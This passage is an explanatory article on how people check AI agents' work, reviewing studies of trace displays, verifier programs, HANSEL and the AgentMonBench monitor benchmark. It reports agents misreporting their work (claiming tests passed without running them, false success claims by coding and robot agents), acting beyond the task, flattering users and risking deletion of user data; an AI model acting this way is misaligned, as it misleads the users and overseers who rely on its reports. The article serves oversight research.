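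The agent's assumption about residency seemed to depend on the website's layout. For a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. So a parent who had checked one answer would have been wrong to expect the same assumption in the other.

Some participants trusted the log over the browser. One believed a log that recorded three items in the pizza basket when the browser showed only two. Others noticed an error and didn't mind. One who received five of the six tuna recipes said that was "probably good enough".

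Current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The more lasting finding is that people overlooked guesses that changed the answer, even with the full trace in front of them.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

For the next study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, all linked to marked-up screenshots:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citations:** a short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots.
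- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements that the answer has to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

For the aquarium question, a specification might include the requirement "Covers four visits" and the assumption "The family does not live in Washington".

Participants judged finished answers to research questions and could still view the full trace. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

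| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but the comparison isn't fair, because each design had its own questions. For instance, people saw flowcharts with questions about hikes in Yellowstone and the dog genome, and specifications with one about gyms near a park. Participants could also answer that there was too little information to judge. The researchers counted this as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two wrong answers shown with each of the other designs.

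People also spent the most time with the specification and went back to the full trace most often when using it, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They may have caught more errors because they checked more, and the list of assumptions could have prompted that checking. Some complained that the specification separated the answer from the work behind it.

### A faster check that caught no more errors

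The last study tested a design that combined the specification with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the combined design for the other four.

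| | Ordinary trace | Combined design | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The effect size here is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. For the time taken, the spread was about 61.7 seconds:

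g = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.97 = −0.65

Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For time, it runs from a large saving to a slight delay, so the experiment suggests but does not establish that the combined design is faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Both calculations treat the judgements as independent, although one person could contribute several, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

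The rise from 73% to 77% is a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers, which two people rejected with the ordinary trace and nobody rejected with the combined design.

The combined design may also have removed a useful warning, the feeling of being unsure about a wrong answer. With the ordinary trace, people were much more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the combined design, confidence was almost the same for right answers (4.71) and wrong ones (4.82). People who feel unsure may look again or ask someone else, but those who accepted a wrong answer with the combined design would have had little reason to.

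### Why a sensible process and green ticks mislead

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One said they could have followed a similar process. In the aquarium task, a sensible agent looks up the day prices, looks up the passes, multiplies and subtracts. An agent that guesses the child's price follows the same outline, so a flowchart of its work could look identical.

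A reasonable process is weak evidence if most failed runs have one too. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, a reviewer should raise her estimate that the answer is right only slightly:

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) = 0.72

The green ticks had a different weakness. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still received a tick, as if it had been checked. One participant remarked that the ticks made the system seem completely certain.

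Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere. The parent, for example, could confirm that 4 × 100 − 250 is 150 and feel that she had verified the answer.

A tick would be more reliable if it were based on something other than the agent's account. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that judges finished runs on the web. It writes its criteria from the user's request alone, because a model that has already seen the run tends to invent criteria that suit what the agent did. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and relies on them over the agent's account when the two conflict.

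The program scores the agent's conduct separately from the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can earn full marks for conduct while failing the task. The program also checks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an added warranty. Two earlier automated judges wrongly passed at least 45% and 22% of failed runs, compared with between 1% and 8% for this one. That is a good reason to base the ticks on such a program, though the researchers didn't test whether its verdicts help a person catch more errors.

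### What an agent's summary leaves out

Many people never read the trace, because the agent's closing summary seems to tell them what they need. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these summaries with software logs of the agents' actions in thousands of real programming sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

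A summary has to omit most of the log, so that figure isn't alarming by itself. The worse problem is a claimed outcome that the agent never checked. In one session, according to the summary, all tests had passed, but the agent had searched through the test files without running them. An agent could similarly tell the museum buyer that her tickets are booked without opening the confirmation page.

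Summaries matched an agent's actions when it had followed its plan, but when it had departed from the plan, they tended to present the work in an order closer to the plan than to the log. A user who had approved the plan would find such a summary especially reassuring.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and found that 69% overstated success. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

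Robots controlled by language models also falsely report success. In *RUIBench* (2026), 82% of the failed attempts by one agent and 71% by another ended with a claim that the task was complete. A fresh model that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70% and 81% of those false claims, respectively. The images often contained evidence of the failure, so having another model check them could catch many false reports with little extra computation.

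The rate of false success claims varies widely between set-ups. *CodeActionBench* (2026) reports them in 3 of 20, 13 of 38 and 11 of 41 failed attempts for its three agents, so a user can't assume that one product's rate applies to another.

### Accounts of failed delegation

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looks at failures from the user's side. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to find those in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They identified 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 types, including ignored instructions, endless loops and actions beyond the agreed task.

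Misrepresentation made up 17% of the reported failures, and the most common form was an agent reporting actions it hadn't taken. These shares describe what people post about, mostly in programming communities, not how often each failure happens.

The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios of five of the 23 failure types and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. People tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. False reports of completed work were among the serious failures that people expected to miss.

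People often don't recall these failures without a prompt. When asked for an example before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 people surveyed described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, though 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. Even the later answers cover only failures that people noticed, so the survey probably understates hidden failures.

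Some users had changed how they reviewed work. One now always read the list of code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Ordinary software produces that list by comparing the files before and after. Mittal and colleagues suggest giving users similar evidence of other work, such as screenshots or short replays, but they didn't build or test this.

### Reopening the pages behind an answer

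A full replay can waste a reviewer's time on steps that don't affect the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only a quarter of the steps were needed to verify the result. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages and failed attempts.

The program HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages that support the agent's answer. It then opens the live pages, repeats the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one run, the agent was looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. A reviewer could see the wrong location at the top of the page and correct it there, keeping the filters the agent had set. An ordinary link might have opened the site's default page and hidden the mistake.

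Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four and a standard display with source links for the other four, and could read the full log with either display.

| | Standard display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correct responses | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
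| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saved was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy wasn't. Participants' confidence rose by more than a point, but they still submitted a wrong answer in about a third of the cases where the agent had been wrong. Some had checked only that the agent took the expected actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar pattern with a quite different display, which makes it more likely that well-organised evidence can raise confidence faster than accuracy.

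One advantage of live pages over a record of the run is that the reviewer can look for things the agent didn't. The parent could tick the residents' box herself and see the price change. Missing evidence can also be informative. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, an agent named a bar near a Philadelphia museum from its general knowledge, without visiting a supporting page. HANSEL would have had no evidence to show, which should prompt the reviewer to check the answer.

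### Finding the decisions worth checking

A run that lasts for days may contain too much evidence even for a selection of pages. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether a language model can act as a monitor that reads the work and points out the decisions a person should verify. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software tasks:

- **SpecGAP:** the researchers deleted requirements from a project's instructions, and the monitor had to find the choices in the code that the instructions no longer covered.
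- **SilentSwap:** they made five changes to each program that altered its behaviour but still passed the existing tests.
- **FeedbackTrace:** they cut off real sessions just before the user objected to something, and the monitor had to identify the decision behind the objection.

In one FeedbackTrace example, an agent's clean-up routine risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

The researchers also built a tool called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which organises the material before the monitor reads it. It groups each request in a recorded session with the actions and responses that followed, and keeps a link to the original text. Ordinary software does the grouping, so no language model rewrites the evidence.

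The next table shows how well eight models located the right evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are averages of the published scores.

| Test | Original material | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.51 | 0.56 |

On FeedbackTrace, the score is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one of the right passages. Even with the graph, monitors found none of them in over 40% of sessions. For three of the models, the average score without the graph fell from 0.67 on the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 on the longest third. The graph raised the score on the longest sessions by about 0.11, but monitors still found none of the right passages in nearly half of those sessions.

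Sun and colleagues also added the graph to OpenAI's Codex for five research tasks. In one, the agent's tests of a connection to an online service had passed only because they reused a stored response. The added review found this and reported to the user that the live connection was untested. Without the review, Codex didn't disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the results don't show how often the method would work.

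The benchmark tests models on software, without human reviewers. Every FeedbackTrace session also contains a decision worth raising, so the main scores don't measure how many needless questions a monitor would produce about a sound run. A monitor could still save a reviewer time by suggesting where to look first, but it misses too much for the reviewer to treat a lack of questions as approval.

### Choosing evidence for the outcome

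No study here compares all the kinds of evidence on the same tasks. The kinds of evidence differ in what they can establish and in how much they depend on the agent.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | What the agent reports having done | Guesses, skipped checks and false claims of success |
| Screenshots | What was on the screen at a given moment | Anything off the screen or between two captures |
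| Replay | The order of events and how the agent responded to them | Pages the agent never opened |
| Reopened live page | Whether the search was right and what else was available | Changes to the website since the run |
| Another party's record | Whether an order or payment went through, and on what terms | Better options, and work that leaves no outside record |

Replays are also slow to watch. At two seconds per step, a 250-step run would take more than eight minutes, and viewers would probably still miss things, as people did with the fast recordings in the dark-pattern experiment. A short replay is more useful once the reviewer has a specific question, such as why the log lists three items when the basket has two.

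For a purchase, the best evidence usually comes from the seller. The museum buyer can open her order on the museum's website herself, compare its date with her calendar, and check her bank account for a single charge of the right amount. These records don't depend on what the agent reports.

The aquarium question leaves no order to inspect, so the parent has to check the prices at their source. An agent could make this quicker by stating any guesses alongside its answer: "You would save about $150. I couldn't find the child's price and assumed $20. I didn't check prices for Washington residents." She could then look up two prices instead of reading the whole trace. If the agent didn't mention the guess, she would have to ask where each number came from and open the page to see whether the price is there.
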